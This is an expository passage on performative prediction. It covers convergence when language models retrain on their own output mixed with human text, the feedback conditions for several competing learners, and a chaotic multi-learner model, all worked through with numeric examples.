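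Hardt analyzes a similar mixture for language models trained partly on their own output. If a share u of each round's text is fresh human writing and the rest comes from the latest model, each round multiplies the model's distance from the human distribution by 1 − u. Any fixed share above zero is therefore enough for convergence. The model also converges if the share shrinks slowly, for example as 1/t in round t, but not if it shrinks as 1/t². If the developer keeps all old text and adds equal amounts of human and generated text each round, the error falls only as 1/√t, so a tenfold reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds.

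This requires far less outside data than the theorem of Wei and colleagues, which requires at least 83%. In Hardt's version, the developer trains on a fair sample of the model's output, whereas in Wei and colleagues' version, users pick their favorites, which amplifies small differences in every round. Both results require human text that the model has not influenced, so writing by people who use a chatbot or have picked up its style doesn't fully qualify.

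### Several learners and one population

Drivers may use several navigation apps, and investors may follow many forecasts of the same price. Each developer then trains on data that the others have influenced. Suppose the outcome is 1 + 0.3 times the sum of all deployed predictions. A lone developer has a feedback slope of 0.3, and retraining converges quickly. If four developers start with the same prediction and all retrain, the combined slope is 1.2 and retraining diverges, even though a developer who varied only its own model would still measure a slope of 0.3.

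Farina and Perdomo describe a guarantee by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues that accounts for this. Each learner has a feedback ratio, based on how that learner's data respond to everybody's models together, and the guarantee requires the sum of the squared ratios to be below 1. Three learners with ratios of 0.5 meet this condition because their sum is 0.75, but a fourth would raise it to 1.

Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to this case without any such limit. If every learner uses a no-regret procedure, no learner could have done better on average on the same data by switching to a single fixed model. However, the stable object is a mixture of whole rounds, so competing companies could reproduce it only by drawing the same past round at the same time and redeploying the models they used in it.

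Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show that learners who update in steps that are too large can produce chaos. In their model, higher predictions push the outcome down, with total strength L. Each learner divides a total weight of 1 among several features. In each round it shifts weight toward the features that would reduce its error, by an amount set by a learning rate η. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the weights converge to the stable point when the learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough, even with only two features. In one simulation, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7, η is 0.05 and L is 14. Starting from a weight of 0.20, the next values are 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. A run that starts from 0.21 looks similar at first, but after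 nine rounds the two runs are at 0.59 and 0.45.

In this model, the chaos comes from strong feedback combined with large updates, not from a jump in people's response, which is linear. It can occur with a single learner whose influence is large enough. It doesn't contradict the theorem on mixtures, because a fixed learning rate does not guarantee that average regret falls to zero.

Piliouras and Yu suggest that adding learners eventually makes chaos inevitable. This follows if each new learner adds influence, as a hedge fund does when it brings new capital into a market. If new learners only divide the same users among themselves, L need not rise.

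In the simulated example, small errors near the stable weight shrink only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48. With L at 14, the learning rate η can be up to 0.032. If competitors' growth raises L to 29, the limit falls to 0.016. A stable system could therefore become unstable because competitors had grown, even if the developer kept its own model and learning rate unchanged.
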